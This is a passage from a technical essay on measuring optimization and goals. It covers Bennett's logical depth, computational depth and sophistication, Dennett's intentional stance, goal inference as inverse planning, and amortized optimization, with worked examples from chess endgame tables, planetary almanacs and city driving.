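The proof works by joining programs together. Suppose a shallow string has a program that runs in a million steps and is compressible by fewer than 10 bits. A process with a 500-bit description then turns this string into a new one in another million steps. Together, they make a program that prints the new string in about two million steps. The original program can be recovered from the combined one, so a very short description of the combined program would also give a very short description of the original. The combined program is therefore compressible by fewer than 10 + 500 bits, plus perhaps 100 for overhead. So the new string can't be, say, 10^12-deep with 610 bits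 of significance, because this program prints it in far fewer than 10^12 steps and is compressible by fewer than 610 bits.

If the process tosses coins, the combined program has to contain the tosses. They are almost always incompressible, and the chance that they are compressible by *k* bits is below 2^−*k*. The process therefore has about a one-in-a-million chance of producing a string that is deep at 630 bits of significance, 20 more than the limit. The exact law also allows for a polynomial change in running time and a small loss of significance.

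The slow growth law allows fast copying. A computer can copy a chess table from a disk in a moment, but then the disk is part of the input, and it was already deep. Bennett's example is a flask of sterile nutrient solution. The second law of thermodynamics allows the solution to turn into a culture of bacteria, but the slow growth law makes it extremely unlikely to do so quickly. If someone adds a single bacterium, the flask soon fills with bacteria, because that bacterium already contains nearly all of the culture's depth.

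For the same reason, copying an object or padding it with zeros or random digits hardly changes its depth. Noise lowers the significance without changing the depth. The rook-endgame generator is about 88,000 bits shorter than the compact table, so one could corrupt many entries before the evidence disappeared. Bennett also imagines replacing every accident in the Earth's history with the output of a fixed pseudorandom program. The organisms in that world would have very low Kolmogorov complexity but about the same depth as real ones.

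Two objects can each be shallow but deep as a pair. If *x* is a deep string and *r* is a random string of the same length, flipping the bits of *x* wherever *r* has a 1 produces a string that looks like coin tosses and is almost certainly shallow, as *r* is. But anyone who has both strings can quickly recover *x*, so the pair is deep. If a chess table is encrypted this way, an observer without the key *r* can't detect the computation that produced it.

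### How evidence disappears

A system can go through a long history and end up shallow. Bennett (2018) shows this in *Occam's Razor, Boltzmann's Brain and Wigner's Friend* with a row of black and white cells that follow a simple reversible rule. A cell's next color differs from its previous one if exactly two of its four nearest neighbors are black. From a regular pattern with one small irregularity, the rule produces an intricate wake, and for a long time the row gets deeper with each step.

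Suppose there are 10,000 cells, and that the rule and the starting pattern together take 1,000 bits to describe. After a million steps, one can describe the row by giving the rule, the starting pattern and the number of steps. That number takes 20 bits, so the description takes 1,020 bits, compared with 10,000 for a printout of the row. But after about 2^9,000 steps, the number itself takes 9,000 bits to write down, unless it is a round number with a short name. Describing the row by its true history then takes as many bits as the printout. Since producing the row from the printout is fast, the row is shallow again, even though the rule has kept running.

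Natural systems lose their depth in less extreme ways. According to Bennett, bacteria are probably still deep just after they die, but the carbon dioxide and water they decay into are shallow. The Sun's ratio of hydrogen to helium is evidence of its age, but turbulence probably soon erases details such as where past sunspots were. Age alone doesn't make an object deep. An old rock contains isotopes that show how long ago it solidified, but Bennett doesn't call it deep because a computer could simulate its aging quickly.

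Nobody can calculate depth in general, for the same reason that nobody can calculate *K*. One can prove that a string is deep by running every program up to a time limit and showing that each one that prints the string is compressible, but this takes exponential effort. Proving that a string is shallow requires a fast program that prints it and a proof that the program is not compressible, and such proofs are generally impossible. An observer can therefore sometimes establish that a long computation produced an object, but can't rule this out for a string that looks random.

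### Measuring depth in bits

Antunes, Fortnow and colleagues, in *Computational Depth*, propose a simpler measure. Their basic *computational depth* is the difference between the length of the shortest program that finishes within a time limit *t* and the length of the shortest program overall:

depth at limit *t* = *K*^*t*(*x*) − *K*(*x*).

With a limit of 2^30 steps, the shortest usable program in the toy example is the one with the hint, and the computational depth is 30 bits. With a limit of 100,000 steps, only the printout is usable, and the depth is 9,010 bits. With a limit of 2^41 steps, the depth is zero. Logical depth is a time, measured at a fixed significance level, while computational depth is a number of bits, measured at a fixed time limit. Both describe the tradeoff between running time and extra program length, and *Depth as Randomness Deficiency* (Antunes, Matos and colleagues,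 2008) characterizes depth as this tradeoff.

Computational depth is easier to work with, but it doesn't automatically obey the slow growth law. *Low-Depth Witnesses are Easy to Find* (Antunes, Fortnow and colleagues, 2006) shows that no efficient process can increase it if certain standard conjectures about hard problems are true, and that some such conjecture is necessary. *Feasible Depth* (Doty and Moser, 2007) proves a slow growth law for two other versions of depth, one limited to machines that run in polynomial time and the other to machines with finite memory.

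*Sophistication*, a measure introduced by Moshe Koppel, leaves out running time. It splits a description into a rule and the data the rule needs, and is the length of the shortest rule for which rule and data together are about as short as the shortest program. For coin tosses the rule is "print the data", so their sophistication is close to zero. In *Computational Depth and Reducibility*, Juedes, Lathrop and Lutz describe depth as closely related to sophistication. Koppel claimed that depth and sophistication are equivalent for infinite strings, but his proof contains an error, and they can differ.

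Sophistication ignores anything a planner could do in practice, although it sounds suited to picking out the organized part of an object. The rule must produce an output for any data. One such rule, which takes perhaps a few hundred bits to state, is "treat the data as a program, run it for at most 2^400 steps and print the result". The generator for perfect chess needs only about 10^50 steps, so it can go into the data. If we allow a few hundred bits of slack in the total length, a complete table of chess moves therefore has almost no sophistication.

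A string has high sophistication only if its shortest programs run longer than any limit one can state briefly. *Algorithmic statistics* (2016) makes this connection exact by measuring time on the *busy beaver* scale, which is based on the longest that any halting program of a given length can run. On that scale, Bennett's depth and measures like sophistication give the same curve. According to *Computational Depth*, a talk abstract from Rutgers, the most sophisticated strings are the deepest and encode the halting problem. No evolutionary process or training run could produce such a string, so logical and computational depth are more promising signs of an optimizer.

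### Why a table of best moves looks like a trace

Depth can be a sign of long computation in the past, even when a system is fast now. A player with an endgame table answers in an instant. But if the table is deep, then by the slow growth law no short, fast process could have made it from shallow materials, except by great luck. A long computation must have happened earlier, in the table's own past or in the past of whatever it was copied from. For chess tables this was a search. For an animal's reflexes it would be evolution, and for a neural network it would be training.

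Juedes and colleagues describe depth as computational work that has been added to information and stored in its organization. They also prove that an infinite sequence must be deep if access to it makes it possible to solve more than a negligible share of all solvable problems within a fixed time limit. A random sequence contains far more information than a list of which programs halt, but it is much less useful, because it helps only with problems that one could solve quickly by tossing coins anyway. The theorem applies to finite systems only by analogy, but it suggests that a system able to pursue very many different goals quickly would have to contain a lot of stored computation.

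*Low-Depth Witnesses are Easy to Find* shows that if a logical formula has at least one solution with very low computational depth, a solution can be found efficiently. So a formula is hard to solve only if all its solutions are deep, and a solution that required a real search bears some trace of it.

This argument overstates the depth of the table for king and rook against king. The generator takes about 10^8 steps, and printing the table's 1.3 million bits takes about 1.3 million, so making the table from scratch takes only about 76 times as long as copying it. Changing the universal computer can square a running time, so a factor of 76 is too small to count as depth. Larger tables have the same problem, because analysis time and printing time grow together.

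A small extract can be much deeper for its size. Bennett notes that a fragment of a large system can contain evidence of the depth of the whole. For example, the best moves in 100,000 seven-piece positions, spaced evenly through the list of all 4.2 × 10^14, take 500,000 bits to store and 500,000 steps to print. If the only short program works through every seven-piece position at about 200 steps each, it takes nearly 10^17 steps, or about 200 billion times as long. A program that searches forward from each of the chosen positions might find most of the moves much sooner, which would make the extract correspondingly less deep.

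### Depth without a goal

Suppose an almanac predicts the positions of eight planets on every day for a thousand years, giving two angles for each planet at 20 bits each. That comes to about 117 million bits. A short program with Newton's laws, the masses and the starting positions could calculate the table by moving the planets forward an hour at a time. With nine bodies and about 100 steps for each pair per simulated hour, the calculation takes 3 × 10^10 steps, roughly 270 times as many as printing the result. By this comparison, the almanac is deeper for its size than the rook endgame table.

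People compile almanacs for a purpose, but a camera that photographed the sky every night for a thousand years would collect nearly the same numbers. No step in the calculation chooses anything. As in chess, shortcuts reduce the depth. Kepler's ellipses directly give a planet's approximate position on any date, so an almanac with coarse angles is shallow. Only the small deviations caused by the planets' pull on each other require either the long simulation or a lot of extra data.

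Other deep objects have even less to do with goals. The digits of π may be deep, and the row of cells is deep for much of its history. *Computational Depth* contains a proof that many deep strings exist. More than half of all strings of *n* bits have no program shorter than *n* − 1 bits that prints them within 2^*n* steps. Each of the first 2^(*n*/2) of these in alphabetical order can be specified by its place in the list, which takes about *n*/2 bits, but no program nearly that short can print it within 2^*n* steps. For *n* = 10,000, this gives 2^5,000 strings with a computational depth of around 5,000 bits, and each is deep only because of its place in a list.

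Deep objects also make their surroundings deeper. Bennett once found the pull-tab of a beer can on the ground outside a hotel and remarked that such a thing is so implausible, except as a byproduct of evolution, that it probably made the ground nearly as deep as the civilization that produced the beer. One can correctly infer from the ground's depth that optimizers were involved, but the ground itself pursues no goal. Asked to compare the pull-tab with the Alhambra, Bennett said the palace was deeper, "but maybe not much". Depth is therefore a poor guide to how much purpose went into an object.

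The almanac's lead over the chess table grows much larger if we measure time in parallel steps, with many processors working at once. Machta, in *Complexity, parallel computation and statistical physics*, measures a system's history by the number of such steps needed to simulate it. He wants a measure that doesn't give a larger sample of gas a longer history merely because it contains more molecules. He also wants the measure to make a galaxy and a hurricane roughly comparable, although a galaxy forms over hundreds of millions of years and a hurricane in days.

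Machta applies his measure to typical states of a system rather than to single tables, but one can count the parallel steps behind a table in the same way. Backward analysis of the rook endgame needs 16 or 17 rounds, and separate processors could handle all the positions in a round at once, so a few hundred parallel steps might be enough. In the planetary simulation, each hour's positions depend on the hour before, so the almanac takes about 8.8 million consecutive steps and has by far the longer history on this count. Processors can divide up the work of comparing many alternatives, but often not the work of following a single chain of causes.

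A very deep object might not have a long history. Bennett mentions *Boltzmann brains*, imaginary brains with false memories that form briefly through the random motion of particles. Similarly, an accidental copy of Block's table would be as deep as one that programmers had filled, because depth is a property of the contents.

### Goals without depth

People readily say that a thermostat has a goal, but its one-line rule is about as shallow as a policy can be. A real thermostat, with its casing and circuit board, is deep though, for the same reason as the pull-tab. That depth comes from the engineers and the society that made it, and a decorative box with no sensor could be just as deep.

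Even if we deny that a thermostat is an optimizer, as Kenton and colleagues deny that it is an agent, a planner can also be shallow. The generator for the rook endgame is a program of about 10,000 bits that contains both a goal and a planner. If it is close to the shortest possible, it is nearly incompressible and therefore shallow. Bennett calls an object *ambitious* if giving it to a universal computer as input starts a long computation that eventually ends. Such an object determines the computation but contains no evidence that anybody has carried it out. Depth appears only in the output, so it can be a sign of what a planner has done but not of the planner itself.

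Some optimizers leave no depth, even in their output. If a program searched all of chess and reported only whether White can force a win, the answer would be a few bits long. A search for the shortest path across an empty field ends in a straight line, which can be described without a search.

### What has to be added to depth

One might require that the computation behind the object compared alternatives by some criterion. This excludes the almanac, whose short program only computes the planets' motions, but it doesn't exclude enough. A program can produce a table of prime numbers by testing one candidate after another. Bennett also constructs a provably deep string with a program that simulates all short computations and picks the first *N*-bit string that they are very unlikely to print. Both programs apply a criterion to alternatives, but it would be odd to say that the table or the string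 pursues a goal.

A better requirement is that the criterion be quick to check and the best alternative slow to find, as in Levin's search problems. It is easy to see whether a finished game of chess ended in checkmate, but finding the moves that force it takes a long analysis. Bennett's deep string does not meet this requirement, because checking the criterion means running all the computations again, which takes as long as the search. The next prime does not meet it either, at least for numbers of moderate size, because it is quick to find as well as to check.

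Bennett calls an object *y* deep relative to *x* if every program of nearly minimal length that computes *y* from *x* is slow. Suppose an observer already has a fast simulator of the environment. The almanac is shallow relative to this simulator, because she can copy its output. The list of best moves is still deep, because a chess simulator shows what follows from each move but not which move is best.

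Kosoy's measure separates the two cases in much the same way, because it counts computing time for the goal and beliefs as well as for the policy. If we attribute the goal of being right to a machine that recites planetary positions, the beliefs we attribute to it must already include the motion of the planets. The long calculation therefore counts both for the beliefs and for the policy, and roughly cancels. For a player of the rook endgame, the rules and the goal take little computation, and the long analysis counts only for the policy.

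Even with this requirement, the criterion used to produce an object need not be a goal of the object. Suppose someone trains a neural network to predict planetary positions. Its errors are quick to measure against past observations, but good weights are slow to find, so the weights may well be deep in the required sense. The optimizer was the training process, and the finished network may do nothing more than an almanac does. The network that Langosco and colleagues trained to reach a coin also shows that the goal that best explains later behavior can differ from the training criterion.

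Physics may offer a harder case. Bennett asks to what extent matter at equilibrium can have *ground states*, the arrangements with the lowest energy, that are hard to compute. If some material does, a slowly cooled sample might settle into an arrangement that takes a long time to compute but whose energy is quick to calculate. The sample would meet every condition so far, yet few people would say that a crystal has a goal. One difference is that the crystal's criterion, low energy, can't be separated from the forces between its atoms. In the chess generator, one can replace "give checkmate" with "force a stalemate" without changing the rules of chess, and the same procedure then produces a different table.

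## Predicting a stronger player: knowing the result without knowing the moves

Depth measures the computation in an object's past. Predicting a system also requires computation by the observer, and knowing the system's goal can spare her most of it. A chess player facing a much stronger opponent can't predict the opponent's moves, since anyone who could would play just as well, but he can be almost certain that he will lose.

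The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, describes a novice who plays against a powerful chess program. The novice can't imagine everything the program might do on the board, but he can easily predict its behavior in the wider world, because he knows it won't reach out and upset the board.

In earlier essays, Yudkowsky asked what it means to believe that Garry Kasparov plays better chess than some other grandmaster. A weak player would guess the same next move for both men, so the belief doesn't change the moves he predicts. But it leads him to give more probability to final positions in which Kasparov has won.

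Yudkowsky also imagined a machine that plays at random according to his own guesses about Kasparov. If he thinks there is a 10 percent chance that Kasparov will make a certain move, the machine makes that move 10 percent of the time. Each of the machine's moves is as hard for him to predict as Kasparov's, but the machine would play far worse. Suppose every position offers six plausible moves, one of which loses, and the observer can't tell which. A player who picks among the six at random gets through 40 moves without a losing one about once in 1,500 games. The observer's confidence in the result therefore comes from knowing what Kasparov is trying to achieve and that he is good at it, not from her guesses about single moves.

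### Martians and a stockbroker

In his 1971 paper, Dennett tied a system's goals to whoever was trying to predict it. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) conceded that he had sometimes given the impression that a thing could have beliefs for one observer and none for a cleverer one. He rejected that view, arguing that an observer is free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but how well it works is an objective fact.

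The philosopher Robert Nozick challenged Daniel Dennett with a story about Martians who know so much physics that they can calculate, days in advance, the ink marks that will record the closing Dow Jones average. They never need to think of anyone as wanting anything, so from their point of view people seem to have no goals.

Dennett replied that these Martians would miss something real. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors and predict every motion of his fingers and vocal cords. Countless other motions, even by other people, would have had the same effect on the market. If the Martians don't notice this, they have missed a pattern, even though all their predictions are correct.

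Dennett then imagines a contest in which a Martian and a human watch Mrs. Gardner answer the telephone. She asks her husband, who is coming home within the hour with his boss, to pick up a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will soon stop in the drive and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian predicts the same thing but has to calculate, among much else, how the car brakes at an intersection five miles away to avoid a collision. The human's success looks like magic to a Martian who doesn't think in terms of goals.

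The two predictions agree, so the advantage of using the goal here is that it takes less computation. The human's prediction would also hold if the husband took a different road or bought the wine at another shop, while the Martian would have to redo its calculation. A Martian with unlimited computing power could simulate a million variations and notice that nearly all of them end with the husband arriving in the drive. The regularity that Dennett calls objective would show up in those simulations, but only an observer who can't run them needs the goal to make predictions.

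Dennett excludes trivial goals for a similar reason. A lectern behaves as if it believed it stood at the center of the civilized world and wanted to stay there. This belief and desire add no predictive power, because we already knew the lectern would stay put and made them up to fit.

### Betting on patterns

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, states the idea in terms of description length. He shows pictures made of 900 black or white dots, which a dot-by-dot list describes in 900 bits. The dots form black bars, but some dots are the wrong color. One can describe such a picture as "ten rows of ninety, ten black, then ten white, and so on, with the following exceptions". If 1 percent of the dots are wrong, listing the exceptions takes about 73 bits. If a quarter are wrong, it takes about 730 bits, which still saves around 170. If half are wrong, the description saves nothing. For Dennett,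 a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone can find that description.

This criterion does not depend on running time, but time matters when Dennett asks which of two real patterns to use. Jones and Brown bet on the next dot. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts many errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he makes fewer errors, but his predictions take much more work. Brown says his pattern is more real. Jones answers that he is getting just as rich, because he can make more bets.

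Suppose the bets pay even money, and Jones is wrong 25 percent of the time and Brown 5 percent. If each always stakes the fraction of his money that makes it grow fastest, Jones's money doubles about every 5.3 bets and Brown's about every 1.4. Jones therefore keeps up if he can bet roughly four times as often. Neither is mistaken about the data, and which pattern is better depends on how long each prediction takes.

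Dennett's largest example uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule about their neighbors. In principle, someone could build a chess-playing computer out of about 10^13 of these cells. To predict one move by applying the rule directly, an observer would have to follow a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand generations, or about 10^18 updates. An observer who recognized that the cells were playing chess could instead look for White's best move.

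However, this comparison is with the alternative that requires the most computation. Once the observer knows that the cells are running a chess program, she could run a copy of it on a laptop. That might take 10^9 steps per move, and it would reproduce the program's bad moves as well as its good ones. Predicting from the goal saves much less computation when compared with running this copy, and it is less accurate about the moves.

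In *Every Thing Must Go* (2007), the philosophers James Ladyman and Don Ross give an account of what exists that compares rival patterns. Roughly, they call a pattern real if it supports predictions beyond the data already seen, if it encodes something with less logical depth, and so less computing time, than the raw record, and if no other real pattern of lower depth does the same job. They ask what a physically possible device could compute, so their criterion doesn't depend on the limits of human observers. By this standard, the copied program in the Game of Life example may well be better than the goal for predicting the exact next move. The goal can still be better for predicting who wins, because the copy has to play the whole game.

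An observer of the cells also needs a rule for translating them into chess moves, and a contrived enough rule could find chess moves in any pattern. *Really Real Patterns* (2022) tests for a pattern by how difficult it is to interpret, and argues that if a system really has a pattern, a short program can compute the interpretation. As with goals, though, a short program may be very slow. A translation program that looks for the best move itself and then reads it into the cells could be quite short, but it would be doing the planning attributed to the cells.

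### A driver in a city

In another of Yudkowsky's examples, a friend drives him to the airport in a city he doesn't know. He can't predict any of the turns, but he can predict that they will end up at the airport. He would make the same prediction if his friend lived somewhere else and had to take a completely different route.

To calculate what the goal saves, one has to fix the question that the observer must answer. The question should cover many trips with different destinations, because for a single trip a procedure could just print the word "airport". For each question, one then compares the fewest steps needed without using the goal, *C*₀, with the fewest steps needed when the goal is known, *C*₁. If finding the goal takes *F* steps and the observer asks the question *m* times before the goal changes, the goal saves

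*m* × (*C*₀ − *C*₁) − *F* steps.

Suppose the city is a grid with *n* intersections on each side. The driver knows how long each block takes and follows the fastest route, which never leads away from the destination. The driver's navigation program can find this route by working backward from the destination, as in the rook endgame, and computing the shortest remaining time from every intersection. It compares the two roads that lead toward the destination at each intersection, so it makes about 2*n*² comparisons. If *n* is 100, that is 20,000 comparisons, while the destination is one of 10,000 intersections and takes 14 bits to store. An observer who runs a copy of the program to predict where the trip ends needs at least 20,000 steps, while one who knows the destination needs about 14. In a city with 1,000 intersections on each side, the numbers are 2 million and 20.

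For other questions, the destination alone isn't enough. The table shows how many bits of uncertainty remain if the driver crosses the 100-by-100 grid from corner to corner:

| Question | Destination unknown | Destination known, no planning | Destination known, 20,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does the trip end? | 13.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Which of four directions comes next? | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| What is the whole route of 198 blocks? | about 400 | 194 | 0 |

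Knowing the destination narrows each choice to two directions, but there are about 2 × 10^58 ways to cross the city without turning back, and picking one takes 194 bits. An observer can remove this uncertainty by planning only if they have the map and the travel times. Yudkowsky was a visitor and had neither, so he could not have predicted the next turn with any amount of computation.

If each doubling of computing time counts as one bit, the 20,000 comparisons count as about 14 bits. They are worth making for the whole route, where they save 194 bits, but not for a single turn, where they save one, or for the end of the trip, where they save none.

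### When the goal stops helping

In chess, knowing a player's goal can contribute little to predicting the next move. In *True Believers*, Dennett estimates that perhaps half a dozen of the legal moves in a typical position have any merit. With 30 legal moves, this provides about 2.3 of the 4.9 bits needed to identify the move. In *Real Patterns*, he says that the intentional stance can usually rule out only 90 percent of the legal moves, which provides 3.3 bits. An observer who wants to predict the exact move has to plan as well as the player does or copy the player's program. Dennett sees the same limit in stock trading, where nobody can predict a trader's exact purchases from the trader's goals, but one can be confident that a particular trader won't buy utilities today.

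The goal is also little help in predicting the result when neither player is much stronger than the other, because both want to win. The observer needs an estimate of strength, such as the Elo ratings that chess federations use. A lead of *d* rating points gives an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)). For a lead of 400 points, this is 91 percent, which removes about 0.56 of the one bit of uncertainty about who wins if we ignore draws. A lead of 200 points gives 76 percent and removes 0.2 bits, and equal ratings remove nothing. The calculation takes a few steps, but the ratings come from many earlier games, so the observer relies on computation the players did in those games.

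The observer may have to do the planning after all if someone tries to keep the driver from the airport by closing roads while he is on his way. The grid has 19,800 blocks, so there are 196 million ways to close just two of them. To know whether the driver will get through, the observer has to work out what both sides will do, much as she would to predict the result of a chess game between equals. Even without an opponent, she can't tell from the destination alone that an open route exists, and checking the map for one could take as long as planning the route. People skip this check because they know that others reach the airport every day.

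One might also object that predictable results with unpredictable steps are too common to be evidence about goals, since even a coin, which surely isn't an optimizer, produces them. A commenter in *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence*, a discussion of one of Yudkowsky's essays, points out that anyone can predict that many coin tosses will come out close to half heads without being able to predict any single toss.

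The difference appears when something disturbs the process. In 10,000 tosses, the number of heads will almost certainly be near 5,000. If someone turns the first 1,000 coins to tails by hand, the later tosses don't make up for it, and the expected number of heads falls to 4,500. But a driver who has to leave his route because of an accident still arrives at the airport. We can predict the coin tosses from statistics with little computation, so attributing a goal to the coins doesn't reduce the work, but we can't predict from statistics how a driver will respond to an obstacle he has never met before.

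This comparison doesn't distinguish planners from simpler mechanisms. A thermostat also recovers from disturbances, so an observer can predict tomorrow's room temperature without knowing the weather, which determines when the heater runs. The loan-seeking version of Block's lookup table recovers too, so the computation the observer saves doesn't depend on the machine's internal workings.

### Information that a limited observer can use

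The numbers in the driver table depend on how much the observer can compute, and a theory published in 2020 makes this dependence precise. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Yilun Xu and colleagues start from a set *V* of predictors that the observer is able to use. Let *H*_V(*Y*|*X*) be the lowest average surprise, in bits, that any predictor in *V* achieves when it predicts *Y* from *X*. The usable information that *X* gives about *Y* is then

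*I*_V(*X* → *Y*) = *H*_V(*Y*) − *H*_V(*Y*|*X*),

where *H*_V(*Y*) is the lowest average surprise without *X*. If *V* contains every possible predictor, this is the ordinary mutual information that Claude Shannon defined.

In Shannon's theory, processing data can't add information about anything else, but it can increase the information that an observer with limited computing power can use. Suppose she has a chess position and the code of a program that always makes the same move in the same position. In Shannon's sense, she has all the information about the program's next move, about 5 bits. If she can't run the program, she can use very little of that information. If someone runs it and gives her the output, she can use all of it.

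We can measure the information a goal gives in the same way, by how much knowing the goal lowers the best achievable surprise. In the driver example, the destination gives 13.3 bits about the end of the trip, whether or not the observer can plan. It gives 1 bit about the next turn to an observer who can't plan and 2 bits to one who can. A goal thus gives nearly everyone the same information about results, but it gives more information about actions to observers with more computing power. As before, the goal has to vary from trip to trip. If every driver went to the airport, the best predictor in *V* would have that destination built in, and being told the goal would add no information.

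In *Agentic System as Compressor*, Qin and Zhang (2026) also make compression depend on a budget. They measure how many bits a system of language models and tools needs to reconstruct something to an observer's satisfaction. On 6,005 moves from 100 online chess games, a language model that treated the games as plain text needed 9.83 bits per move. When a chess program listed the legal moves and the model only had to divide its probability among them, this fell to 6.55 bits.

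Qin and Zhang count the difference of 3.28 bits as the value of the list. But choosing at random among 30 legal moves takes only about 4.9 bits, so the model's own predictions seem to have been worse than guessing. The experiment measures knowledge of the rules and gives no information about the goal of winning.

Their experiments on short stories are more relevant. The system needed more bits when the judge applied a stricter standard for accepting a reconstructed story, just as the exact route takes more bits than the destination. When the system tried 64 candidate summaries of a story instead of one, the average length fell from 292 to 128 bits. That search happens while the summary is being written, so for the reader it is precomputation. These small tests, which the paper calls exploratory, don't involve goals. They add an example of the tradeoff between bits and computation, but no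 new way to decide whether a system has a goal.

### Finding the goal

So far the observer has known the goal, and she often learns it with little effort because someone states it. Mrs. Gardner's husband says when he is coming home. Dennett notes that nobody could attribute to a person the desire for a two-egg mushroom omelet with French bread and lightly chilled white Burgundy unless the person asked for it. When nobody states the goal, the observer has to infer it from what the system does.

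Inferring the driver's destination is still feasible. A crude method calculates the best route to each of the 10,000 possible destinations and compares it with the turns so far, which takes about 200 million comparisons. A better method calculates the shortest times to every intersection from the starting point and from the driver's present position. A destination is still possible if the time to the present position plus the time from there equals the shortest time from the start. This takes two passes over the map and 10,000 checks, or about 50,000 steps. But many destinations may remain possible until late in the trip, when there is less left to predict. The inference is most useful when the driver makes the same trip every day.

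The number of possibilities grows much faster if people can have several goals at once. Someone with up to 30 possible errands could be running any of 2^30, or about a billion, combinations. In *Intentional communication*, van Rooij, Kwisthout and colleagues report a 2010 proof by Mark Blokpoel and others that inferring the most probable combination of goals is *NP-hard* in general. If the usual conjecture in complexity theory is right, no algorithm solves every case of such a problem in time polynomial in its size. The formal problem takes as given how likely each action is under each combination of goals, so this difficulty is in addition to the computation needed for planning.

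Blokpoel and his coauthors also found that the problem is tractable when the set of candidate goals is small or when the most probable combination of goals has a high probability. A small set helps because it limits the number of combinations, so three possible errands give only eight.

A high probability helps because it lets the observer discard alternatives early. Suppose the best combination has a probability of one half. She considers one errand at a time and drops any partial combination whose probability is below one half. At most two can survive each stage, because the probabilities of all partial combinations add up to 1. With 30 errands, she examines at most about 120 partial combinations instead of a billion, although she must be able to calculate their probabilities quickly. So goals are easy to infer when the behavior makes them obvious, and hard when many combinations fit about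 equally well. In *A computational-level explanation of the speed of goal inference*, Blokpoel, Wareham and colleagues (2014) examine how people infer goals so fast.

People who want to be understood can make their meaning easier to infer. In van Rooij and colleagues' model, a sender chooses actions that serve the sender's own purposes and also lead the receiver to infer the intended message. To do this, the sender may have to simulate the receiver's inference many times while planning. Someone who wants to hide a goal could use the same simulation to choose actions that make the inference fail.

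### How people do it

Psychologists have compared such inferences with human judgments. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, showed people animations of a figure moving through a simple maze with several objects. In their model, the figure can stay put or move in eight directions. It incurs a penalty of 1 for each straight step and √2 for each diagonal step until it reaches its goal, so a rational figure takes the shortest path. The model allows for some randomness, with better moves more likely than worse ones. It then uses Bayes' rule to infer the goal from the path.

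In one experiment, people judged the figure's goal while it was still moving. In another, they judged afterward what its goal had been at an earlier point, and in a third, they predicted what it would do next from what they had seen. Baker and colleagues compared versions of the model in which the figure has a single fixed goal, may change its goal, or may pursue subgoals. They also tested a simple rule that looks only at the figure's latest movements. This rule is a limiting case of the model with changing goals, because if the goal can change at every step, earlier steps are no evidence about the current goal.

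They conclude that people's judgments in this setting are close to what approximately rational inference would give, and that people are flexible about what kind of goal they attribute. This conclusion is about which goals people infer, and doesn't establish that people calculate the value of every position in the maze for every goal, as the model does.

That calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds. Alanqary, Lin and colleagues point out in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* that eight blocks can stand in about 400,000 arrangements, and they consider it implausible that people evaluate them all. Ten blocks have about 59 million arrangements. The paper therefore models an agent with limited effort. The agent draws a random search budget, looks ahead until the budget runs out, carries out the partial plan and then plans again. It can also confuse its goal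 with a similar one or make a wrong move by accident.

The observer infers the goal with an algorithm called *Sequential Inverse Plan Search*. Like related methods, it keeps a sample of hypotheses, checks them against each new observation and gives more weight to those that fit. Each hypothesis includes a goal and the agent's current partial plan. Suppose, as an invented example, that the observer keeps 100 hypotheses, each plan looks at 20 arrangements, and the agent plans 10 times. The observer then examines 20,000 arrangements. With five possible goals, a planner that evaluates every arrangement has to calculate about 2 million values for eight blocks and about 300 million for ten. The example illustrates why the saving in computation grows with the size of the world. In their comparison, Alanqary and colleagues avoided most of the older model's computation by evaluating only the arrangements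 that occurred in the animations.

The limited planner also explains failures better. In one animation, an agent that wants a red gem uses its only key on the first of two locked doors and gets stuck. People recognize that it wants the red gem as soon as it opens the first door, although they can see that it will fail. At that moment, the older model's inference shifts toward the yellow gem, because yellow is the only one the agent can still reach without a key. This is the same kind of error as concluding that a wasp wants to drown in a sugar-water trap. In another animation, the agent stacks letters to spell "cwoer", and people correctly guess that the intended word is "cower".

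The limited planner's inferences correlated at 0.88 and 0.89 with the average human judgment across 16 animations in each of the two settings. But only 18 people in one experiment and 27 in the other gave usable data. Alanqary and colleagues also adjusted every model's parameters separately for each animation, which favors the model with the most ways to make mistakes. The older model did slightly better in the gem puzzle when the agent's only mistakes were accidental moves, and fairly well on short-sighted plans with blocks, where the agent needed only one or two moves to correct itself.

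Knowing that a weak chess player wants to win is a poor guide to his next move, so it also helps to model him as a limited planner. An observer who assumes that he looks two moves ahead can search to the same depth, which takes far less computation than finding the best move, and she may predict his blunders too. As the player gets stronger, she needs more computation to predict each move but less to predict the result.

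## A chess network that plays without searching

Engineers have trained neural networks to copy the evaluations of chess programs that search through possible continuations. During a game, such a network does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each move and doesn't work through the opponent's replies. Like the endgame tables, it relies mostly on computation done before the game. But chess has far too many positions to store, so the network has to respond to positions that nobody worked out in advance, and it sometimes gets them wrong.

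### Learning the answers to a search

A *direct optimizer* takes one problem at a time, compares possible solutions by how well they serve the goal, and picks the best. *Amortized optimization* means learning a fast mapping from situations to good actions, so that acting requires no search. The name comes from accounting, where amortizing a large expense means spreading it over many years. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) explains that these methods use the structure that similar problems share, and that they can be many orders of magnitude faster than solving each problem separately.

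*Meta Optimal Transport* (2022) gives a formal version that follows Amos. Let *J*(*z*; *φ*) be the cost of choosing solution *z* in situation *φ*, and let *z**(*φ*) be the solution with the lowest cost. Training adjusts the parameters *θ* of a model *ẑ*_*θ* to make its average cost over many situations as low as possible. The *amortization gap* is the average extra cost that remains:

gap = average over *φ* of [ *J*(*ẑ*_*θ*(*φ*); *φ*) − *J*(*z**(*φ*); *φ*) ].

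Suppose a program decides how far before a stop line a car should start to brake. At speed *v* the best distance is *v*², and the cost is the square of the distance between the car and the line when it stops. A direct optimizer simulates braking from many distances and picks the one that stops the car at the line. An amortized program applies a rule learned from speeds 1 to 4. If the rule has to be a straight line, the best one is 5*v* − 5:

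| Speed | Best distance | Distance from the rule | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| 4 | 16 | 15 | 1 |
| 6 (not in training) | 36 | 25 | 121 |

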